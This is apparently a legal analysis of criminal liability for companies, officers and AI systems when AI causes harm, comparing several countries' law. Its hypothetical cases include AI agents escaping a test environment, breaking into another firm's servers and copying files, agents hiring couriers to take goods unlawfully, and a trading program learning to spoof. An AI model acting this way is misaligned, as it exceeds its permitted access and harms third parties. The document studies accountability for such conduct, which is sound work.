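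The closest precedent for the car case is the conviction of CAV Aerospace for corporate manslaughter in 2015. A falling stack of metal killed a worker at a subsidiary's warehouse after senior managers had received warnings for several years that dangerous amounts of stock were piling up. The court fined the company £600,000.

No court has yet decided how this Act and section 250 interact. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies in industries such as construction and transport that section 250 could make them guilty of a manager's gross negligence manslaughter. But the 2007 Act abolished that common-law offence for companies when it created corporate manslaughter, and section 250 does not expressly repeal the abolition. A prosecutor could argue that section 250 prevails because it is the later law and applies to any offence, but the defence would answer that Parliament does not normally undo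 a specific abolition by implication. Corporate manslaughter is the safer charge until a court settles the question.

Prosecutors can also act before anyone dies. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses in a way that does not put the public's safety at risk, as far as reasonably practicable. The prosecution only has to prove that there was such a risk. The company must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. No individual has to be guilty, and the fine is unlimited. This would be a promising charge against a company whose driverless cars cannot detect people at night, although the Health and Safety Executive usually leaves accidents on public roads to the police.

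### Failing to prevent someone else's crime

Since 2010 Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, from 1 September 2025, fraud. A company commits one of these offences if an "associated person" commits the underlying crime in the circumstances the statute describes, whether or not senior managers knew. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, an associated person can be anyone who performs services for the company, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary, and sometimes a contractor.

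Unlike section 250, these offences give the company a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures against bribery, or reasonable ones against tax evasion and fraud. The fraud offence applies only to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Fitzpatrick said that settlements over the bribery offence had brought in more than £1 billion since 2015.

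None of these offences covers physical harm caused by an AI system, because each depends on a specified economic crime, and those crimes do not include manslaughter or computer misuse. In 2022 the Law Commission put forward options for new failure-to-prevent offences, including one on computer misuse, but Parliament has adopted only the one on fraud.

Adding more crimes to the lists would not be enough, because a person must still commit the underlying crime. An AI agent performs services for a company in the everyday sense, but in law it is not a person who can commit fraud or break into a computer. To cover accidents, Parliament would have to base the offence on the harm the system caused. It could keep the procedures defence for companies that had taken proper care.

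### The Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets special rules for self-driving vehicles. The government may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and conditions. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the company that developed it, which is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take control, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey.

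The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge. As under the French rule, this person is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. They can still be prosecuted for being drunk or having no licence. They also lose the protection if the car asks them to take over and they do not do so within a set period. But the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, and if an offence results from its failure to do so, the user keeps the protection.

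The company is held responsible for the car's driving mainly through regulation, so a dangerous manoeuvre by the software is not in itself a crime by the company. If an authorised car runs a red light, the government can order the company to prevent it from happening again, compensate people who suffered loss or pay a penalty. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may link it to turnover. The government can also suspend the authorisation.

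The company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to supply safety information it had to provide. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

A more serious offence applies if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and someone is then killed or seriously injured in an incident of that kind. An individual can receive up to 14 years in prison, and a company an unlimited fine. The prosecutor does not have to show what the government would have done with the information, but the company can escape conviction by proving that the original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

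The British offence carries a heavier penalty for the misinformation when someone has died, unlike the American charge against Boeing, but prosecutors do not have to prove that a repair would have prevented the death.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. The table draws on the official text of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as it stood on 11 June 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

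| Part of the Act | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsafe parts, now covering software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | Almost entirely in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Authorisation of vehicles, penalties for bad driving and the safety-information offences | Not in force |
| Protection of the user-in-charge | No practical effect until the government can authorise vehicles |

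The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and its consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026. The *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, an official guide, gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act.

Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that the company Wayve runs its cars on Uber under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. No operator had used the new permit route by early September. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that fully driverless passenger services had not yet started anywhere in Europe. If one of Wayve's cars killed someone today, the police would therefore first investigate the person at the wheel, as police did in Tempe.

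### The three cases in the United Kingdom

Corporate manslaughter fits the car case well. The company owed a duty of care to people on the roads where it ran its cars. The executive postponed the fix as a member of senior management, and the written warning would help show that the breach was gross. The prosecutor must still prove that the breach caused the death, but can rely on the decision to keep the cars running after dark.

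The executive is probably also a senior manager under section 250 and acted within their authority. If the executive is guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, the company might be guilty of it too, depending on how the courts resolve the conflict with the 2007 Act.

The fine for corporate manslaughter has no legal maximum. For companies with a turnover above £50 million, the sentencing guideline starts at £7.5 million in the more serious cases and goes up to £20 million, and judges can fine much larger companies more. £20 million is about ten hours of this company's revenue, but far more than the maximum fine for the same death in France or, under current law, in Germany.

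If the Automated Vehicles Act were fully in force and the company had withheld the warning from the government despite a duty to report it, the prosecutor could also charge the aggravated safety-information offence. This charge would be available because the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of hitting people who cross in the dark, which is how the pedestrian died.

In the second version of the case, section 250 would probably not help the prosecution. A team leader is unlikely to run a substantial part of the company's activities, and may not be guilty of manslaughter if the executive would have postponed the fix anyway. Corporate manslaughter is a more promising charge, because the jury can ask why senior management had not set up a reliable route for warnings about deaths. If management had set one up and the team leader deliberately evaded it, the company would probably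 be acquitted. If warnings regularly got lost and nobody senior had checked, a conviction is realistic.

The safety-information offences could also apply here once they are in force, if the company had assured the government that its cars could detect people at night. The company could be guilty even if no executive knew this was false, unless it could prove due diligence. Its lawyers would cite *Tesco v Nattrass*, where a similar defence succeeded because the company's system was sound and only a junior manager had failed. Section 250 does not remove that argument, because it attributes only senior managers' crimes to the company. But a system in which a warning about deaths can get no further than one person looks much less sound than Tesco's.

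The agent case shows most clearly why section 250 still requires a guilty human being. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives computer misuse as an example of an offence a company may now commit if a senior manager directs or authorises it. Here, senior managers authorised a test, but none directed or authorised access to the other firm's servers. Even if they knew about the earlier break-in, this would not prove the intent and knowledge that the Computer Misuse Act requires. If a junior tester noticed the intrusion and told the agents to copy more files, the tester could be guilty but the company would not be, whereas an American court could convict the company on those facts.

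If the copied files contained personal data, an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018 may fit better. The Act makes it a crime to obtain such data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that controls it. A senior manager who knew about the first break-in and approved another test without improving the safeguards might be reckless, and section 250 would then make the company guilty too. The prosecutor would have to prove that the manager knew of the risk to personal data in particular. If only junior staff had read the record of the first break-in, this prosecution would fail too.

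If the agents had shut down a hospital's monitoring system and a patient had died, the company could be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter, which does not require anyone to have intended the break-in. The prosecutor would have to show that senior management had run the tests with gross carelessness and that the company owed the patient a duty of care. That duty is doubtful if nothing had suggested that the agents might reach a hospital.

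## When the software acted and no employee committed an offence

If an offence requires intent and no person had it, a company cannot be derivatively liable, because there is no intent to attribute to it. In the agent case, the conduct required for a computer crime has occurred, but an American prosecutor could look for a guilty mind across the whole workforce, and a British prosecutor could look among senior management, and neither would find one.

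The problem will grow as software takes over more of a company's work. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis points out that the law has always defined corporate misconduct by what employees did, so automation could make companies increasingly immune from liability. Weigend adds that firms might replace employees with machines for that reason. Firms have much stronger reasons to automate, but automation has the same effect on liability whatever the motive.

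The gap can remain even when a human carries out the physical act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap replacement part, and the agent pays a courier to collect one from a warehouse whose owner never agreed to sell it. The user asked for something lawful and the courier believes the job is honest, so neither commits theft.

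### Switzerland: an offender nobody can identify

Switzerland has held companies criminally liable since October 2003. Under the first paragraph of article 102 of its Criminal Code, reproduced in Lawbrary's *Art. 102*, an offence committed in the course of a company's business counts as the company's own if poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the act to a particular person. The maximum fine is 5 million francs. The second paragraph covers a short list of offences, including money laundering, bribery and financing terrorism. A company is liable for these if it failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence, whether or not an individual is liable.

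The wording might suggest that a badly organised company can be guilty when all its employees are innocent. Prosecutors tested that reading in a case against Swiss Post, which also provides banking. In February 2005 a trust company told a post office that it was expecting 5 million euros and wanted to withdraw 4.6 million francs in cash, supposedly to buy a gemstone. The post office paid out the cash. According to Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability Clarification By The Federal Tribunal*, the money came from a fraud and vanished after the customer's representative handed it to someone in Rome. The staff had followed internal rules, which required them only to check that the account held enough money.

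*La responsabilité pénale de l'entreprise après l'arrêt « La Poste Suisse »* (Macaluso and Garbarski, 2017) recounts what followed. The prosecutor dropped the case against two counter employees, because they had not intended to launder money, and never opened one against the compliance officer who had approved the payment. A court convicted Swiss Post anyway in 2011 and fined it 250,000 francs, in effect treating the compliance department as the offender. The cantonal High Court acquitted the company in 2015, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in October 2016. It held that both paragraphs require one or more human beings to have fulfilled every element of the offence, including the mental element. Convicting a company without meeting that requirement would impose strict liability, which the legislature had rejected.

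The prosecutor need not identify that person. But Lenz & Staehelin's *Leitentscheid zur strafrechtlichen Haftung des Unternehmens für Geldwäscherei* (2016), a law firm's note on the ruling, stresses that somebody must actually have had the relevant knowledge, and that it is not enough for the information to have existed somewhere in the company.

Article 102 therefore helps only when there is an offender who cannot be identified. Suppose several testers share one account, and the logs show that someone using it saw agents inside a stranger's server and typed an instruction to continue. That person committed an offence. If the company's poor record-keeping makes it impossible to identify them, the company is held criminally responsible instead.

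Macaluso and Garbarski note that the judgment does not expressly require a single person to have fulfilled all the elements of the offence. The court also remarked that Swiss Post's procedures were not so complicated that nobody could understand them as a whole. A large AI developer's procedures might be that complicated, and a prosecutor could then try to combine what several people knew. In the agent case, combining their knowledge would still not establish intent, because none of them had even part of the required intent.

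The first paragraph also gives an odd result in the car case. Negligent homicide is not on the list in the second paragraph, and the executive who postponed the fix is known, so a Swiss court could convict the executive but not the company. The same would be true in the second version if the team leader committed the offence, because the team leader is also known. The company could be convicted only if its records were too poor to show who had received the warning.

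Even for listed offences, convictions at trial are rare. Fischer and Mueller (2026) report that the Federal Criminal Court first convicted a company of bribing foreign officials in January 2025. The company's chief operating officer had taken part in the bribery, so the case involved human intent.

### Australia: a culture that tolerates crime

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to allowing a company to be convicted without a guilty individual. A company has the intent, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance.

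"Corporate culture" here means an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the whole company or in the part where the events took place. If a bank's rules forbid staff to copy customer files onto private laptops, but everyone in one office does it and no manager objects, a court can look at the practice and disregard the rules.

The courts have not settled whether these provisions cover an offence that no human committed. The wording favours the prosecution because it attributes the state of mind directly to the company. But the factors a court may consider include what the employee, agent or officer "who committed the offence" believed senior managers would allow, which suggests that the drafters assumed a human offender. The courts have had little opportunity to settle the point because prosecutors have seldom relied on corporate culture and Parliament has excluded the provisions from important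 areas, such as much of financial-services law.

The Code's rule on negligence is clearer. A company can be negligent even if none of its employees was, because the court can consider their conduct together. Evidence of negligence includes poor supervision and the lack of an adequate system for getting information to the people who need it. Those failings match the second version of the car case almost exactly. But state law covers most homicide in Australia, so the federal rule would not normally apply. A prosecutor in Victoria could consider the state's offence of workplace manslaughter, which can cover deaths of members of the public and carries a maximum fine of about 20 million Australian dollars for a company.

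Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a more general way to find a company's state of mind. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows its intentions through the systems it adopts and keeps, which can include automated processes as well as paper procedures. A court would ask what a system is for and what it can be expected to produce. If a lender's software adds a charge customers never agreed to, and the lender leaves it in place after thousands of complaints, the court could conclude that the lender intends to overcharge, without finding an employee who planned it.

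A 2024 decision of Australia's High Court shows the kind of evidence Bant has in mind, although it was a civil case. A training college had dropped two checks that protected students from recruiters enrolling them in unsuitable courses. Enrolments rose, and the court held that the college had acted unconscionably. But its managers knew why the checks had existed, so the case does not show what a court would do if the system itself were the only evidence of wrongdoing.

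The objection to both approaches is that they can treat carelessness as intent. A company that merely failed to build a law-abiding culture could be guilty of a crime that a person can commit only deliberately. The objection is serious for the "failed to maintain" part of the Australian rule, which looks much like negligence. It is less convincing where the company saw breaches and tolerated them, because courts draw similar conclusions about people who keep doing something after learning what it causes.

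### Treating the software as an employee

Another approach would keep derivative liability but let software take the employee's place. Michigan traffic law, which has counted an automated driving system as the driver since 2016, offers a modest precedent. Weigend cites an American author who concludes that manufacturers should be liable when the system commits a traffic offence. That works for running a red light, which normally requires no mental element, but it does not resolve cases where the offence requires intent.

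Diamantis tries to supply the intent as well, starting from the philosophical idea that a notebook someone relies on to remember addresses can function as part of that person's mind. Applied to companies, this idea means a court could sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide. In US futures markets, for example, spoofing is the crime of placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. If a bank's trading program learned by itself to spoof, the bank would, on this view, have intended to cancel the orders even though none of its traders knew about them.

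According to Weigend, Diamantis would hold a company liable only if it both controls the algorithm and benefits from its work. Control means the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. The benefit requirement narrows liability where several companies have some of these powers.

Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a broader defence of such ideas in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that courts have always inferred or imputed intent, and sometimes treated it as a fiction, to allocate blame and manage risk, rather than simply reporting what went on in someone's head. This describes contract law well, but criminal trials less well. A jury may infer that a man who fired a gun at his neighbour meant to hit him, but he can still persuade it that the gun went off by accident. The bank in the example would have no comparable answer, because it would be guilty even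 if it proved that everyone there would have stopped the program at once.

In that respect the proposal amounts to strict liability. Its supporters can reply that American companies are already guilty when employees disobey clear instructions, as Hilton was when its purchasing agent threatened a supplier. But Hilton's agent was a person who chose to make the threat. Software makes no such choice that the law could attribute to the company, which is why Weigend rejects this route. The proposal would fit American law far better than German or Swiss law.

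### Blaming the company for how it ran the software

Weigend would instead punish a company for its own negligence. This rule would apply only when nobody could trace the harm to a guilty individual, for example because experts could not explain a malfunction, several causes had combined or the system had learned dangerous behaviour on its own. As in Diamantis's test, it would cover only companies that controlled the system and benefited from it. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the company had been careless in designing, training or supervising the system, and that proper care would have avoided the harm.

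Weigend compares the company to a dog owner. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but an owner who knows that it tends to bite can train it and keep it on a lead. The comparison also explains how a company can be careless about something unforeseeable, which might seem a contradiction in the proposal. The company is careless if it leaves a system to learn unsupervised, or uses it when nobody can say whether it will behave safely.

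Dutch courts already reason in a similar way when they ask whether a company accepted the conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. Section 130 of the German Act also punishes poor supervision if a breach of duty follows. Weigend's rule would go further, because it would not require a human to have committed the underlying offence.

Weigend takes seriously the objection that the threat of prosecution could discourage companies from using machines that save labour and do more good than harm. On this view, society could accept the remaining accidents and compensate victims through insurance. Weigend replies that this is a reason to require negligence, not to rule out punishment. It is harder to explain why a company should be guilty of carelessly allowing a computer break-in when a person who did the same would usually commit no crime. The best answer is probably to create a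 separate offence of failing to supervise a dangerous system, rather than to convict the company of hacking. Under French law, companies can already be convicted for lapses that are too slight to convict their managers.

In 2021 the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law discussed two proposals for offences of roughly this kind, the 2018 draft on harmful programs and an alternative based on workplace-safety law. Under the alternative, a statute would name those responsible for an AI system and require them to take reasonably practicable measures against harm. A prosecutor would have to prove that they failed to take such measures, but not that they had a guilty mind. Singapore has not enacted either proposal.

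The safety-law model puts the duty directly on the company, so it avoids the problem of attribution. Inspectors and courts have decades of experience judging what is reasonably practicable on a building site, which makes the duty less vague than it sounds. They have little experience of this kind with AI systems, though, and it may be difficult to name the responsible party. Giannini and Kwik criticise recent reforms for overlooking that the producer of an AI system is not a single entity. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. A statute would have to give each of them a duty it could perform.

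Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable for some public harms and systemic risks. This rule would be easy to apply, but a developer could be convicted no matter how careful it was. A conviction would therefore not show that the developer did anything wrong, and a regulator's penalty or a civil claim would work just as well.

Some of the proposals would not create new liability. Mukherjee and Chang would infer human fault from a system's safeguards and predictions, and would treat the goals the system pursued as a proxy for intent. They would then draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that adapted the system, the company that deployed it and the user.

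In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The graph could show whether the user, or a developer who had removed a safeguard, had steered the agents towards copying. That would be useful in a trial where the defendants blamed each other or the software. But a system's goal does not prove that a human shared it. If the graph leads back only to people who made honest or careless choices, the prosecutor cannot prove the intent that the offence requires.

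### Punishing the AI system itself

In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch made one of the most careful arguments for convicting AI systems, although they ultimately advised against it. They focused on harm that cannot be traced to any blameworthy person. They argued that punishing an AI system would not be incoherent, because companies can be punished though they have no feelings either, and some offences already require no mental element. As Weigend quotes them, the law could treat some systems as reasoning well enough "to manifest insufficient regard" for other people's interests.

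In 2014 two artists in St Gallen gave a bot a weekly budget of bitcoin to spend at random on an illegal online market, and exhibited whatever arrived, including ecstasy pills. The Swiss authorities seized the exhibits, destroyed the pills and returned the rest without charging anyone. They had no need to consider charging the bot, because the artists had known what such a market sold. Abbott and Sarch's argument concerns cases where there is no one like the artists to charge.

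Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder answer the obvious objection that software cannot be guilty by arguing that guilt is not a fact about the brain. Society attributes freedom and responsibility to people, and it could do the same for robots if it came to expect them to obey norms. Weigend considers this probably the most sophisticated argument on that side and concedes that nobody can disprove it as a prediction, but thinks people are unlikely to expect this of machines. Comparing robots with companies also does little to support holding robots criminally responsible. A company makes decisions through its managers, who can be deterred, and it can compensate its victims, whereas today's robots can neither be deterred nor pay compensation.

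It is also unclear what the punishment would be. Engineers can retrain or delete a model without a trial, and as far as anyone knows a model does not experience deletion as a penalty. Supporters answer that a conviction could still express public condemnation and give victims some satisfaction. Weigend cites survey research in which a fairly large share of people favoured punishing robots, though many of them realised that this would not achieve the usual purposes of punishment.

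A more practical worry is that convicting the software would shield its makers from blame. A company could express regret over its convicted model and release the next version. The law could guard against this by allowing the company to be prosecuted as well, just as managers can still be prosecuted when their company is convicted. It could also require each system to have a fund to pay fines, but the company would have to provide the money, so this would amount to fining the company through an additional defendant.

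Abbott and Sarch concluded that the benefits would not justify such a radical change, and preferred modest new offences for people and wider civil liability. Krook also finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a recent German book on the subject, Spilgies (2026) reports that most such books reject the idea both as current law and as a reform. Legislators have shown little interest. The European Parliament raised the possibility of "electronic persons" in 2017, but the Commission did not include it in its proposal for the AI Act, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personality.

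### The agent case under each rule

A Swiss court would acquit the company. Computer intrusion requires at least conditional intent, and it is not among the offences listed in the second paragraph of article 102. The company could be convicted under the first paragraph only if someone had accepted the risk of another break-in and the company's poor organisation made it impossible to identify that person. Here the prosecutor can probably identify everyone who ran the test, and none of them committed the offence.

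An Australian prosecutor could make more progress. Under the federal computer offences, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so starting the test may be enough for the physical part of the crime. The law would then attribute that act to the company. The prosecutor would rely on the testing team's culture to prove that the company intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If the team routinely logged break-ins and started the next run, the company arguably tolerated them. But one earlier incident is weak evidence of a practice, and the defence would argue that the provisions presuppose a human offender. Evidence would also be a problem under Bant's theory, because a single escape looks more like a fault in the system than its purpose.

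The proposals would lead to different results.

| Proposal | Result in the agent case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diamantis: software as employee or part of the company's mind | Company probably guilty | It controlled the agents and wanted the results of the test |
| Weigend: negligent supervision | Company guilty if it was careless | The record of the first break-in showed what the agents might do |
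| Singapore's safety-law model | Company guilty if it omitted a practicable precaution | The law would have to count copying data as harm |
| Krook: strict liability for developers | Company guilty if the offence covers such intrusions | Its precautions would not matter |
| Mukherjee and Chang: operational evidence | No conviction for intrusion | The evidence leads back to people who did not intend the access |
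| Punishing the AI system | Agents guilty, if the law recognised their goals as intent | The company would lose a model at most, unless it was also charged |

Suppose the company had rebuilt its test environment after the first break-in, hired outsiders to try to break out of it, and resumed testing only when they failed. If the agents then escaped through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, Diamantis's test and Krook's offence could still lead to a conviction, but Weigend's rule and the Singapore model would not. Acquittal seems the better result, and the firm whose data the agents copied could still sue for its losses.

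## Charging directors and officers

A court can fine a company but can imprison only people. Prosecutors have three grounds for charging a director or senior manager. The person may have taken part in the offence, for example by reading a warning and deciding to keep the cars running. They may have failed to prevent the offence despite a legal duty to act. Or a statute may make them criminally liable for it because of the position they held.

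Whether liability rests on participation or position matters a good deal in an AI company. Krook notes that a decision sometimes lies with an identifiable person, such as the chief executive or chief risk officer. But where the problem of many hands arises, a prosecutor who has to prove participation may find nobody to charge. A rule based on position avoids this difficulty, because every company has someone in charge, but it may punish a person who did little wrong.

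### A supermarket president and his warehouses

American food and drug law comes closest to punishing officers for their position. In *Dotterweich* (1943), a jury convicted the president of a company that shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that the statute did not require awareness of wrongdoing and covered everyone with a responsible share in the shipment.

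The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) explains what that responsibility involves. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse too, and they still found signs of them the following March. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

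The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. An officer is guilty under this doctrine if their position gave them the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and they failed to do so. The prosecution did not have to prove further "wrongful action", such as gross negligence. It could also use the Philadelphia letter as evidence, because mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities. After that letter, Park had reason to doubt his whole system of delegation.

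An officer has a defence if they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. They must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power. The Court remarked that a president who cannot control daily conditions in 874 shops may still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. Lower courts have been strict about the defence. In a later case, an officer named Starr blamed a janitor who had ignored instructions and mice that had fled a newly ploughed field. The appeal court upheld the conviction because a responsible officer must anticipate that subordinates may fail.

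The penalties can be heavier than Park's. The defendants in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2016) were the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son, its chief operating officer. Salmonella from their eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill in 2010. Both men pleaded guilty on the agreed basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

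The DeCosters argued that the constitution forbade imprisoning them for what others had done. The appeal court replied that they were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak. Tests of the hens and barns had come back positive more and more often since 2006, yet the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The court concluded that the two men had been negligent, so the case does not show that a careful officer could go to prison.

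Courts limit when Congress can create crimes that don't require a guilty state of mind. The doctrine developed for "public welfare" offences, which protect people from dangers they cannot easily check for themselves, such as contaminated food. The Eighth Circuit also reasoned that the penalty was relatively small, at most one year in prison, and that a misdemeanour conviction did not gravely damage the men's reputations. Manslaughter is not a public welfare offence, and a conviction carries a heavier penalty and gravely damages a person's reputation. The Clean Water Act also names responsible corporate officers, but its criminal offences generally require negligence or knowledge.

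For AI, the doctrine therefore matters mainly in medicine. Food and drug law covers medical devices, including some diagnostic software. So the head of a company that sells defective tumour-detection software could face the same kind of charge as Park, but the head of a driverless-car company could not. The liability Graham describes in the AI Agent Accountability Act falls on operators and developers, not on their officers as such.

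### Consent, connivance and neglect

In the United Kingdom, an officer's guilt often depends on an offence by the company, whereas in derivative liability the human offence comes first. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director, manager or similar officer is guilty of the company's offence if it occurred with their consent or connivance or because of their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

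An officer consents by knowing what is happening and agreeing to it, and connives by knowing and looking away. Neglect means failing to do something the officer's job required, including asking questions when the circumstances warranted it, so an officer can be neglectful without knowing what is happening. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), a Scottish court upheld the conviction of a council's director of roads after a worker fell to his death from a bridge over the Clyde. The director had neglected to draw up a proper safety policy for his department.

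Section 37 applies only to people with real power over the company's affairs. In *Boal* (1992), a case under a similar fire-safety provision, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of an assistant manager who had been running Foyles, a London bookshop, while the general manager was on holiday, because he did not decide company policy. For the same reason, a team leader in an AI company would usually fall outside section 37.

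Many British statutes do not make officers liable for neglect alone. The Bribery Act, for instance, requires consent or connivance. The corporate manslaughter statute does not apply to individuals, even as accomplices. After a fatal accident, prosecutors can charge an officer with gross negligence manslaughter, which is hard to prove, or use section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act if the company broke health and safety law. The section 37 charge carries a much lower sentence but requires only ordinary neglect.

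### The German leather-spray case

German managers can be guilty of failing to prevent harm if they had a special duty to prevent it. The 1990 leather-spray judgment (*Lederspray-Urteil*) of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) is the leading authority on how such a duty arises from selling a product.

From late 1980, customers of a shoe-care company reported coughing, fever and breathing trouble after using its sprays. Many had fluid in their lungs, and some needed intensive care. The company took silicone oil out of the recipe and returned to an earlier supplier of another ingredient, but the reports continued. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managing directors that tests had found nothing toxic. The directors decided to commission outside tests, improve the warnings on the cans, and consider a recall only if the outside tests revealed a real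 defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. The recall began more than two years later, after the federal health authorities intervened.

The court held that anyone who puts a product on the market that endangers people in normal use has a duty to avert the harm, even if selling it was not careless at first. Here the duty required a recall. The managers could not wait until someone had identified the harmful substance, or rely on the authorities' view that milder measures were enough. Nor did the cost or the damage to the company's reputation excuse them. The court said the result might differ if the harm is slight and a recall might ruin the company, but these sprays made up only 6 to 8 per cent of turnover.

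The meeting also affected which offence applied. The courts convicted managers of negligence for four injuries before it, but of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, for 38 injuries after it, because the managers then knew of the danger and left the sprays on sale. Two directors received suspended prison sentences of 18 months. The heads of two sales subsidiaries, who had adopted the decision after the meeting, received a suspended sentence of one year and a fine.

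The court rejected the defence that a director could not order a recall alone and that the others would have outvoted him. Directors can normally divide their work, but in a crisis that affects the whole company, all of them are responsible, and each must do everything possible and reasonable to bring about the right decision. Otherwise they could all escape liability by blaming one another. The court acquitted the chief chemist, whom the directors had called in to advise them.

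### A model left in service after warnings

Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot, and patients report that it recommends dangerous doses of a common heart drug. The engineers can reproduce the error but cannot explain it. Under the leather-spray judgment, the managers would have to block questions about the drug or take the model offline without waiting for an explanation. Adding a warning to the terms of use would not be enough if the chatbot kept recommending dangerous doses.

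Gless, Silverman and Weigend apply similar duties to self-driving cars. The producer must monitor complaints, react to them immediately and, if necessary, warn customers, recall the cars or stop selling them. A producer that fails to do so can be convicted of injury or homicide, and the offence may be intentional if the producer was aware of the risk. They acknowledge that the industry may find this hard to accept, because the duty can follow from a lawful decision to put a car on the market.

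A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off, which is far easier than collecting spray cans from shops, but it cannot switch off copies whose weights people have downloaded. The leather-spray court held that the producer has a continuing duty because it receives the complaints and customers are likely to heed its warnings. But the law requires only what is possible, which for a downloaded model would mean publishing a clear warning, removing the file from the company's site and offering a corrected version.

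The court also accepted that isolated defects in mass production may be part of the permitted risk. That exception might cover a chatbot that makes rare and unrelated mistakes, but it would not cover one repeatedly reported for the same dangerous error.

Managers of an AI company cannot personally check every model. According to Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, managers who delegate must still choose and instruct suitable people, carry out at least occasional checks, and make sure that those involved can communicate. A manager with a business background does not need an engineer's knowledge, but must ensure that someone in the company has it. A manager who has done all this may trust the staff until there are signs that they are unreliable.

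Ibold argues that these duties are stricter for AI products because many specialists work on them and their risks remain hard to predict after release. But specialisation can also excuse people. An engineer who could not have recognised that a data scientist had chosen poor training data is not at fault. When one company builds a general model and another adapts it, each may say that it lacked information only the other could provide. A manager who knows this could happen should arrange for the companies to share that information before release.

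### Delegating guilt in France

French courts presume that the head of a business is responsible for its compliance with safety rules, but let the head delegate that responsibility. In 1993 the Court of Cassation confirmed that such delegation is allowed across criminal law unless a statute provides otherwise. The delegate must have the competence, authority and means to carry out the task. The delegation must be clear and limited to part of the business, and it does not protect a head who personally took part in the offence.

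A valid delegation transfers criminal responsibility to a subordinate. If the head of a chemical company gives a plant manager control of safety, with a budget and the power to stop production, a court will normally hold the plant manager responsible for a safety breach there and acquit the head. The delegation doesn't protect the company, because the plant manager now counts as its representative.

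Under the requirement of means, a company cannot protect its chief executive by naming a junior engineer "head of AI safety" if that engineer cannot delay a release or spend money without permission. But an executive who hands over real power may have little reason to ask how it is used.

### Two disasters in Japan

In Japan, the offence of causing death by professional negligence applies only to human beings, so prosecutors cannot charge a company with it. They have to prove that particular officers should have foreseen the accident.

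In April 2005 a commuter train on the Fukuchiyama Line took a curve in Amagasaki at about 116 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 70, and hit an apartment building. The driver and 106 passengers died. The operator, JR West, had made the curve much tighter in 1996 but had not fitted a system there to slow trains automatically. Prosecutors charged a former president who had been in charge of railway safety when the track was changed, and a court acquitted him in 2012. A panel of citizens forced the prosecution of three other former presidents, who were also acquitted, and the Supreme Court made their acquittals final in 2017. The railway had more than 2,000 similar curves, no law at the time required the system on them, and nobody had told the presidents that this curve was especially dangerous.

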